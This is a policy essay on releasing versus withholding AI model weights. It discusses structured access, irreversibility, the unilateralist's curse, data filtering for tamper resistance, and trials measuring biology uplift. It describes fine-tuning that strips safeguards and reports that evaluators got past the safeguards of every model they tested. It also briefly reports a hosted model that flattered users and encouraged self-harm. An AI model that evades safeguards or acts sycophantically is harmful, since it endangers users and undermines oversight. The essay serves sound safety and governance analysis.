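The claim that there is no sweet spot is a little too strong if it means nobody can ever separate a dangerous ability from a model's other abilities. Evo 2, a biological model whose developers left certain viruses out of its training data, is a partial exception. Shevlane mentions this kind of training as an option, and he says in his thesis only that such separation is not usually possible. Separation is most plausible when the dangerous subject has its own data. It is much less plausible for a skill like programming, because a model that can find flaws to repair them can also find them for an attacker. Further training by a user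 can also restore some of what the developer left out, as it did with Evo 2.

Disclosure is also permanent. Developers often learn what a technology does to society only after it is in wide use, when it is too late to take back. Shevlane considers an apparent exception, in which Amazon deleted copies of *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles after realising that it had no right to sell them. Amazon could do this only because its own software ran on the devices, and a customer could still have saved the books elsewhere. A laboratory has no such power over the computers of people who download its model. Wasil and colleagues draw the general lesson, for decisions under deep uncertainty, that a developer can publish later what it withholds today but can't withdraw what it has published. This is true of the weights, though outsiders can't recover the months of research they lose while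 waiting.

Finally, recipients can pass information on, and even a developer that chooses its recipients carefully has no guarantee that they will be as careful when they share it.

A hosted model avoids these problems because people can use it without possessing it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard, which lets someone into certain rooms of a building until the owner cancels it. He defines structured access as an arrangement in which the developer controls how a user interacts with a model, by technical and often bureaucratic means. It has to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and stop the user from getting round the restrictions by altering the model or making another. He answers the charge that this centralises power by saying governments or other bodies could regulate access.

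### Two kinds of control

Shevlane uses the term "use controls" for restrictions on what people do with a model. Some are in the software, such as a filter or the model's training, and others are procedures. For example, a developer that doesn't want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis could remove all medical text from the training data, which would be a blunt method, or it could ask customers what they are building and refuse those building diagnostic tools. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 allowed some uses, such as picking out keywords, banned others, such as spam, and required case-by-case review for writing social media posts. A customer could also narrow the model's use without changing the model. If the customer's program placed each question after a few examples in which a chatbot answered only mathematics questions, the model would probably follow the same pattern.

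Controls on modification and reproduction protect the controls on use. Without them, a user could retrain the model to do what the developer had prevented, or build a copy with no restrictions. The simplest of these controls are keeping the weights and training code private and guarding them against theft. A developer can also limit how many questions each customer asks, which makes it slower to collect enough answers to train an imitation. The developer can still permit some changes and inspection without handing over the weights. For example, an outside researcher could send in a program for analysing the model's inner workings, and the developer could run it and return the results.

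Structured access doesn't require an API. Shevlane describes experimental ways to protect a model on the user's own machine, including weights that work well only with a secret key and models whose performance collapses if anyone changes the weights. A self-driving car may need something like this because it cannot rely on an internet connection. But he calls protecting a model this way "an uphill struggle", since the user controls the computer and the developer cannot see what is happening on it.

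Closer control also changed which risks OpenAI discussed. With GPT-2, it could only decide whether to publish a larger version, and it worried broadly about fake text. Its guidelines for GPT-3 also covered uses such as classifying tweets by political sentiment and extracting personal details from data. GPT-2 could probably have done many of the same things. Shevlane thinks people pay more attention to risks they can do something about, although he admits that OpenAI had also had more time to think and a more capable model to consider.

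The API gave OpenAI incomplete control. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that it was hard to write binding terms that permitted one use and excluded a similar one. The company could withdraw a permission, but it had a reason not to, because this would disrupt the businesses that depended on it. OpenAI also controlled only the model, and some researchers thought the published ideas mattered more. If they were right, Shevlane's comparison was that the API would be like a drunk man searching for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

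The tool is also hard to separate from the information because a hosted service keeps the weights in one place but sends out answers, which have all the properties that make weights hard to control. If the model writes a working attack on the hospital's system, the attacker can keep the program after losing their account and give it to others. With enough answers, they may be able to train another model. Cancelling an account prevents only later answers, so a provider has to stop a harmful answer before sending it, or at least before sending many.

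### Are weights more like the smallpox genome or the virus?

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asks whether it would be best to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He writes that anyone who finds the answer obvious should think twice about publishing the algorithms and parameters of an artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most intellectual work. In 2024, he thought open models were plausibly still doing more good than harm, because they helped academics study safety and did not yet seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

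Bengio seems to expect the answer to be no, but actual practice with smallpox is more complicated. Anyone can download the genome from a US government database. The virus itself is kept under guard, and the only declared stocks are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. So the comparison supports publishing model weights if they resemble the genome and locking them up if they resemble the virus.

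Model weights, like a virus's genome, are files. Anyone can copy them perfectly at almost no cost, and the original owner may never notice. Neither file does any harm while it sits on a disk. A person with the genome still has to make the virus, and a person with the weights of a large model still has to find a computer that can run it. On this view, society could tolerate publication and control the equipment instead. Companies that sell synthetic DNA already screen orders, and companies that rent out processors could similarly watch for dangerous models. Wasil and colleagues add that governments find physical materials easier to control than files.

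The argument for comparing a model's weights to a virus rather than to its genome is that someone who has the weights has little work left to do. Making smallpox from its sequence would be a serious project even for a skilled laboratory, as the horsepox synthesis was. Starting a downloaded model takes a few commands, and the smaller ones run on a personal computer. On this view, the genome corresponds to the published method, which a well-funded laboratory could use to train its own model, and the weights correspond to the finished virus. Bengio is interested in controls on advanced chips but considers them insufficient unless developers also secure the weights, because using or fine-tuning an existing model is cheap and does not require the best hardware.

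Weights seem to combine the worse property of information with that of a tool, since they are as easy to copy as a genome and nearly as ready to use as a virus. The nearest precedent may be the Liberator, a 3D-printable handgun whose design spread online in 2013. Wasil and colleagues use it to show that people may download many copies of such a file before anyone removes it, even where the law prohibits it. A developer can guard weights only until the first copy gets out, unlike the two laboratories that can guard smallpox indefinitely.

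Which comparison is better also depends on the harm. In the attack on the hospital, the model's output is the weapon, so having the weights is fairly close to having the virus. Making a real pathogen would still take materials, equipment and practical skill, so for that purpose the weights are more like the genome, except that the model can also teach its user. The better comparison can change after release, because more people can run a published model as computing gets cheaper, much as more people can use a public genome as DNA synthesis improves.

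A general-purpose language model differs from live smallpox in how many people can benefit from it. Almost nobody outside a few laboratories has any use for live smallpox, so locking it up deprives the public of very little. Locking up a language model completely would prevent an enormous number of harmless uses. Shevlane makes a better biological comparison, to companies that make DNA to order. These companies check each order and supply the sequences customers need, but keep the machines themselves.

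### Advertising a model while withholding it

Suppose that a developer keeps its weights private and announces that its new model is exceptionally good at finding flaws in hospital software. Unless someone steals the weights, strangers can't run the model without supervision, but the announcement is still an attention hazard. Criminals learn that hospital software is a promising target for an AI model, whether this one or another. Thieves learn that the weights are worth stealing, and the developer's visible effort to protect them confirms it. Shevlane makes a related point about the documentation that researchers publish with their models. He writes that explaining that a language model is excellent at producing fake news hardly puts bad actors in a worse position.

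If the developer said nothing, hospitals would have no reason to hurry their repairs, and regulators would know as little as the used-car buyers in Bostrom's example.

Selective disclosure works better for news about an ability than for weights, because the news is a fact. The developer can describe the ability to the public in general terms and give the details only to those who need them. Computer security already has a similar practice, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which Wasil and colleagues describe. People who find a flaw share it with others who can help repair it, and tell the public after the repair. Withholding the details gives the hospitals some protection from criminals who read the announcement. It does much less about rival developers, who can learn even from a vague announcement that such a model is possible.

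## The argument for withholding weights, premise by premise

A developer can tell the public what its model can do and still keep the weights, so it has to decide about the weights separately. The argument for keeping them concerns a particular model at a particular time, and it has five premises:

1. The model would enable people to do serious harm that they could not otherwise do.
2. Once the developer releases the weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards.
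3. An API keeps most of the model's benefit, while letting the provider refuse requests, watch for misuse and revoke access.
4. Nobody else will soon release an equally capable model.
5. The costs of withholding, including the power it gives the developer, are smaller than the harm it avoids.

If all five premises are true, the developer should keep the weights and offer the model through an API. Opponents of withholding usually accept some of them. Brooks (2025), who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, argues in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* that governments should permit powerful open models by default. But he accepts that users can undo an open model's refusals, that the developer may be unable to withdraw it, and that the controls at OpenAI and Anthropic measurably lower several risks. He mainly disputes how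 dangerous the models are and how much is lost by restricting them.

### What fails if a premise is false

Suppose again that a model can write a program for breaking into a hospital's appointment system. If criminals could already do this just as easily with other tools, premise 1 is false, and withholding the weights protects no hospital. The relevant risk is the marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. In August 2025 Brooks thought even the best models gave bad actors negligible advantages. He wants governments to restrict open models only when evidence makes them confident of harm, as they would with electricity or the web.

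But a developer often has to decide before it has such evidence. Brooks partly answers this by suggesting that governments could, if necessary, require outside testing before release and a written account of the decision. Such tests could settle premise 1 for some models, but they would miss any ability that nobody thought to test.

If premise 2 were false, the developer could release the weights, watch what happened, and withdraw them if hospitals came under attack. It would have much less reason to insist on an API.

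Premise 3 can fail if an API blocks too much beneficial use or too little harmful use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) lists several uses that require the weights themselves, including research on a model's inner workings, work with data that can't leave an organisation's premises, and use in places without a reliable internet connection. If most of a model's value lies in uses like these, an API loses most of the benefit. But if attackers can easily get round the filters or steal the weights, the API prevents little of the harm. In that case, a developer that still thinks its model is dangerous should offer it to fewer people, or to nobody.

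If premise 4 is false, criminals will soon download a rival's model instead. Withholding then only delays them, which is still useful if hospitals use the delay to repair their systems.

Even if the first four premises are true, it may be right to release the model. Brooks warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies have to rent an essential technology from a few companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that some models might enable acute misuse if their developers released the weights, and that others might concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept them. Premise 5 is that, for this model, the misuse would be worse than the concentration of power.

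Most of the premises are matters of degree, so a weak one may reduce the case for withholding weights without destroying it. For example, an API that stops four in five attacks is less useful than one that stops them all, but still useful. Premise 2 is the closest to a plain question of fact.

### Recalling weights and removing safeguards

Even companies that release weights accept that they can't get them back. Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, call open-weight release "one-directional" in their framework. They recommend a wider margin of safety for open-weight models, so that test results would count against release at a lower level of danger than for a model behind an API. They do not conclude that developers should withhold all frontier weights.

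Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use two OpenAI models to illustrate the difference between hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

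People have also fine-tuned open-weight models specifically to disable their safeguards, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of such text models are in circulation. Modified open-weight image generators are already the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues think someone can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and training, so developers can only hope to make this burdensome.

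The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do this and identifies highly motivated people as the greater concern. But a skilled person can share an altered model with any number of unskilled ones, as Concordia AI and Z.AI point out, so the public's lack of skill offers limited protection. The cost of hardware may offer more. Their framework notes that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers.

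Some people unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless documents. Releasing a model's weights can also make other models less safe, because attackers may study those weights unobserved to find weaknesses in similar models behind APIs.

Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged that such techniques were still immature, because users skilled enough to fine-tune a model could often reverse them.

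### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Refusal training teaches a model not to use something it has already learned. An alternative is to prevent the model from learning it. Evo 2's developers did this with virus genomes, but a language model learns from ordinary text, where dangerous passages are scattered among millions of harmless ones.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering out this text would produce a model that still lacked the knowledge after someone tried to teach it. The study targeted "proxy" knowledge rather than real instructions for weapons. This proxy knowledge consisted of facts about viruses and laboratory methods that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to what a bioweapon maker would need.

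The filter had two stages. In the first, a simple program searched the training text for key terms that another language model had drawn from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subjects. The program let through every document that contained fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of all documents. In the second, a small model trained to classify documents read the rest and decided which to remove. Most documents never reached the second stage, so filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

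O'Brien's team then trained several models from scratch, all with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. They trained one model on the unfiltered text. For another, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the key terms had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training. They also trained a model with a milder filter, which used the classifier in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that the key terms had flagged.

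Ignorance was hard to measure. The standard test offers four answers per question, so random guessing should score 25%, but the team found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the possible answers side by side.

On this harder version the filtered models did about as well as chance. They did no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The team compared them with models treated by circuit breaking, which further trains a finished model to scramble its processing of dangerous text. Before any tampering, the two methods worked about equally well.

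To test how well the models resisted tampering, the researchers fine-tuned each one on text about the unwanted subjects, for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as the models that relied on later training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the unwanted subjects. This makes sense if circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from scratch.

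O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this result. Their longest test took only about 17 hours on two processors, and someone with that equipment could probably keep going. They think good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The dataset they used, together with its tests, had cost over $200,000 to make, and it covered only the fairly harmless proxy. Text on real weapons would be harder to assemble, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need. The team published its models but sensibly withheld the documents its filter had removed, which would have spared an attacker much of the searching.

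A filtered model can also use information supplied in a prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions whose answers were in the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection. But no defence they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They note that a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help. That is somewhat reassuring, though a beginner might still want the passage explained.

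The models in the study were small, weaker than others of their size, and not yet trained to hold a conversation. So the results don't show that filtering would work on a frontier model, which might infer the missing facts from related ones. Later evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works best for removing knowledge of a broad scientific field, and works poorly for narrow topics or for habits such as abusive language. They leave open whether it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, since both rely on mostly the same knowledge.

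This work doesn't affect the first half of premise 2, since nobody can recall a filtered model either. It weakens the second half for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge. A developer worried about biology could release a filtered model and keep only the unfiltered one behind an API, but one worried about attacks on hospital software currently has no such option.

### Whether release helps attackers or defenders more

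A release that helps someone attack a hospital may also help the hospital find and repair its weaknesses, so the argument has to count only the harm that remains after defenders have used the model too. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out conditions under which publishing research reduces its misuse.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after the dispute over GPT-2, when many AI researchers were borrowing arguments from computer security. People who find software flaws often publish them because they believe attackers would discover them anyway and defenders need to know. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that this is often right for software, because attackers have a fair chance of finding a flaw themselves and programmers can usually repair it within weeks. The repair removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the repair to users.

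These conditions don't apply everywhere. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to give up master keys, which are useful, and change locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better shelters against nuclear weapons.

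Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether an attacker would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls into it depends on which part of the work is released. A new scientific idea mostly helps experts, whereas weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model. A criminal gang with a few competent programmers and no data centre is well within the zone for weights.

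To benefit, defenders must also be able to use the knowledge and not already have it. There must be a solution, enough people to work on it, and a way to get it to everyone at risk. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these conditions were often hard to meet in AI because so many of its misuses exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from relying on voices to recognise one another.

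Automatic detection doesn't fully solve the problem, since people who make fakes can use the detector too. Researchers at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to generate fake news so that they could learn to recognise it. When they filtered Grover's articles through their detector, those that passed were harder to detect. Detecting fake voices might also require monitoring everyone's calls.

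Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out the scientific and economic benefits of openness, so it does not follow that release is a mistake overall.

Releasing a model that finds software flaws lets attackers discover ones the software's maker hasn't heard of, whereas publishing a flaw tells the maker what to fix. So our hospital may not belong with the favourable cases, even though its software can be repaired. Defenders can run the same model, and they benefit overall if they repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them. A large software company might manage this, but a hospital with ageing computers and two technicians might not, even after the repair is available.

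### What a delay is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. Suppose that releasing a model's weights, instead of offering it only through an API, would add 1 unit of expected harm and 0.6 units of benefit each year. Withholding the weights also has a fixed cost of 0.2 units for guarding them and setting up customer checks. If nobody else releases an equally capable model, withholding the weights for a year produces a net gain of 0.2 units (1 − 0.6 − 0.2).

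Now suppose a rival releases an equally capable model after four months. From then on, the public has both the harm and the benefit whatever the developer does, so withholding makes a difference for only a third of the year. It avoids 0.33 units of harm and gives up 0.2 units of benefit, but the fixed cost is still 0.2, so withholding leaves the world about 0.07 units worse off.

| What happens during the year | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Fixed cost | Result |
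|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else releases an equal model | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | gain of 0.20 |
| A rival releases one after four months | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 | loss of 0.07 |
| No rival, but a fifth of the harm gets through the API | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | no gain or loss |
| A rival after four months, but defenders use the time to cut later harm by a tenth | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | no gain or loss |

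With these numbers, withholding has to last six months before its benefit matches the loss. The result also depends on how much defenders reduce the harm, as the last row shows. Eight months of the year remain after the rival's release, so defenders who have reduced the harm by a tenth prevent another 0.07 units, which cancels the loss. A developer that withholds a model without telling any defenders what it can do is less likely to get this benefit.

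The fixed cost covers only the developer's expenses, not any danger from the power that withholding may give the developer. With these numbers, adding another 0.2 for that danger would remove the gain even if no rival ever appeared. An expected harm of 1 might also mean either many small thefts or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster with a harm of 1,000. The calculation treats these as equal, though many people would do more to avoid the disaster.

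The example suggests that a developer who expects a rival to release soon should release now. Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with this reasoning. They think researchers should consider the chance that attackers will make the discovery themselves, but not the chance that other researchers will publish it. They want a researcher to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise two developers could each release a dangerous model because they expected the other to, when both would have preferred that neither did.

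Their rule makes sense where developers influence one another. After OpenAI held back GPT-2, Hugging Face and others chose staged releases too. But if a rival will release regardless of what others do, a developer that follows the rule still incurs the loss shown in the table. It might accept that loss hoping to establish a norm, and whether this is wise depends on how many others are likely to follow.

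### The unilateralist's curse

In 2019, two students who disagreed with withholding the full GPT-2 put a copy of it into circulation. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse the general problem. When each of several people can take an action that affects everyone, the action happens if even one of them thinks it is a good idea. The most optimistic person therefore decides for the group, and is quite likely to be mistaken.

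Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models and each cares only about the common good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that release is safe, and otherwise withholds. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five withhold is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is about 41%. With ten developers, that chance rises to about 65%. In general, if each of N developers has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

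None of these developers is greedy or unusually careless. The same thing happens at auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value often wins. Bostrom and colleagues also give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there. Austin thought a few would do little harm, but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

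Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong release would fall back to 10%. For five such developers, the true chance would be between 10% and 41%, or higher if commercial pressure made each more inclined to release.

The unilateralist's curse makes premise 4 harder to satisfy as more developers catch up, because any one of them can end the delay by releasing its weights. It also gives a developer that favours release a reason to doubt its judgement. If four others have examined similar models and withheld the weights, the fifth should suspect it has missed something.

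Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity". When several people can each act alone, each should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They can share evidence and reasoning, although the evidence may itself be hazardous, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, where 1 unit is the typical size of an error, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead if the estimated benefit is above zero. With two people able to act, each should require 0.54 units, and with four, 1 unit.

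Our five developers could also vote and follow the majority. Three would then have to make the same mistake at once, which happens less than 1% of the time if their errors are independent. Scientists have done something comparable by consensus. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped their research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the following February, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

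Giving everyone a veto would be a poor remedy because the most pessimistic person would decide. If a release would be good, but each of the five developers can block it and has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one will block it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A majority vote guards against both harmful releases and mistaken vetoes.

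Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Much of what people now call progress began with someone who ignored the majority. They reply that such successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have made some extra boldness useful in the past.

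*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post written in response, adds Harriet Tubman and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis to the list of people who were right to act alone. Its author thinks that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ideas already hold people back, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. But the author accepts that particular caution is justified in fields such as weapons technology. One reader points out in a comment that a majority who all take their opinions from one guru are not really providing many opinions. Similarly, if five developers relied on a single safety test, their vote would be little better than one developer's judgement.

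In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions often already correct for the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thinks people need to worry about the curse when there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, when regulation is weak, or when a technology is new. He considered future AI, though not the AI of 2016, an example of all three. Releasing the weights of a dangerous model also differs from passing on the drug because there is no later stage at which someone could stop it.

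If developers agreed to vote on releases, they would still have to decide who could vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who could have gained that ability but thought it unwise to try. It may also leave out millions of people whom the decision affects. For frontier models, the voters would be a handful of companies and would not include affected institutions such as hospitals.

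## How much danger access to a model adds

Whether one developer decides on a release or five vote on it, the decision depends on premise 1, that the model would enable people to do serious harm they could not otherwise do. Showing that a model can describe a pathogen doesn't establish this, because a textbook can too. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models and applied them to two kinds of misuse.

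| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threat and who poses it | Hackers, small groups or states search for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already had automated tools for this | Photoshop and face-swapping programs had existed for years |
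| Existing defences | Layers of protection, the same search tools, and rewards for people who report flaws | Websites can take images down, but the software is widespread |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open model | Many real cases; users can fine-tune a model on a particular person |
| Ease of defending against the added risk | Defenders can use models too, and they have better access to their own systems | Hard, since the models run on a laptop and images spread through private channels |
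| Assumptions | Defenders keep the better tools, and improving models don't change the balance much | People will go on misusing models that are already out |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for the images. People could make such pictures in Photoshop long before open image models existed, but that takes some skill, while using a model that somebody has already fine-tuned and shared takes very little. A quick comparison of what the tools can produce would miss this difference and could wrongly suggest that open image models added nothing.

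Kapoor and colleagues also assessed seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Four gave no evidence that open models added any risk, and the study on biology also did not say how large the risk had been beforehand. Kapoor and colleagues judged these studies insufficient to show an increase in risk, but did not call them wrong. Their findings describe research up to early 2024, when Llama 2 was a prominent open-weight model. The low rating for software flaws relied on the assumption that better models would not change the balance dramatically, and models have improved a great deal since.

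The framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits. It also can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

The result also depends on the comparison. Comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet shows what the model adds. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to compare publishing them with offering the same model through an API. Publishing would add all the danger the model could create if the API blocked every harmful request, but it might add little beyond what attackers could gain by fine-tuning if the API blocked none. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that an API is safe. By late 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the Department for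 Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Most of the experiments below compare access to a model with access to the internet alone, often with some of the model's safeguards switched off, so they measure what a model could add without safeguards.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models and 77 to use it with the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally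 catch dangerous requests.

Participants worked alone, in four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

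The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and it finished about six days sooner. The team also divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, more people in the group with models completed the step.

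Because so few participants finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that people with a language model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

### What the trial can and cannot show

A ratio below 1 would mean that language models hindered success, and a ratio above 1 that they helped. The interval includes both, so the trial established neither that the models helped nor that they made no difference. The results are compatible with anything from a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. Hong and colleagues put the probability that the models helped at about 86%.

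The result for the core tasks is even less informative, since only nine people completed them. One more success in the group with models would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead. The group with models had 0.79 times the success rate of the other group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. (The pooled estimate has the same upper end by coincidence.) If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

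The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. The team planned it assuming that 40.4% of people with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 18.8% of people without them. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Both groups in the trial did far worse. A fivefold improvement on a typical task now looks very unlikely for novices with mid-2025 models.

The internet group's five successes also give a rough figure for the existing risk, which the biology study in Kapoor's survey had left out. About one novice in fifteen completed the core tasks without any model. The study gave participants a laboratory and materials and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks, advantages that no real attacker could count on. But participants also faced limits that an attacker might not. They could not ask anyone for help or study between sessions, and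 they had to stop after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case.

It is also hard to estimate how gains in laboratory skill affect the risk of disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated this result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is only an opinion, but it makes sense that the risk would rise less than the skill, because a would-be attacker also needs a motive, materials and a place to work. Even a modest increase in the chance of success could matter, though, for a harm as large as a pandemic.

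### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. If the novices lacked this, better models might not help them much. But if the problem was instead that the models gave them bad advice, the results would be weak evidence about models that give good advice.

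In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND to re-examine the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right materials from a list, a decision that needed no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle.

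But many of the 56 had ordered several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate calculated from the original count. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

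This doesn't prove that good advice would have doubled the number of successes. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or better with their hands, and Rodriguez and colleagues say they can't tell whether the others would have failed later anyway. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so they think a new trial could find a larger effect. This prediction is reasonable, but it comes from rereading an old trial and testing newer models' advice, without anyone following that advice in a laboratory.

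Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also for SecureBio, argue that people use "tacit knowledge" to describe skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic hands-on techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. They accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but doubt that every dangerous project requires it.

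The trial partly supports this view. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But more than nine in ten failed to complete the core tasks. Even if each skill is fairly easy to learn, a beginner with eight weeks will probably not learn all of them well enough to finish.

### Tests on a computer, and people who already have the skill

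Models seem much more dangerous on tasks that require no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

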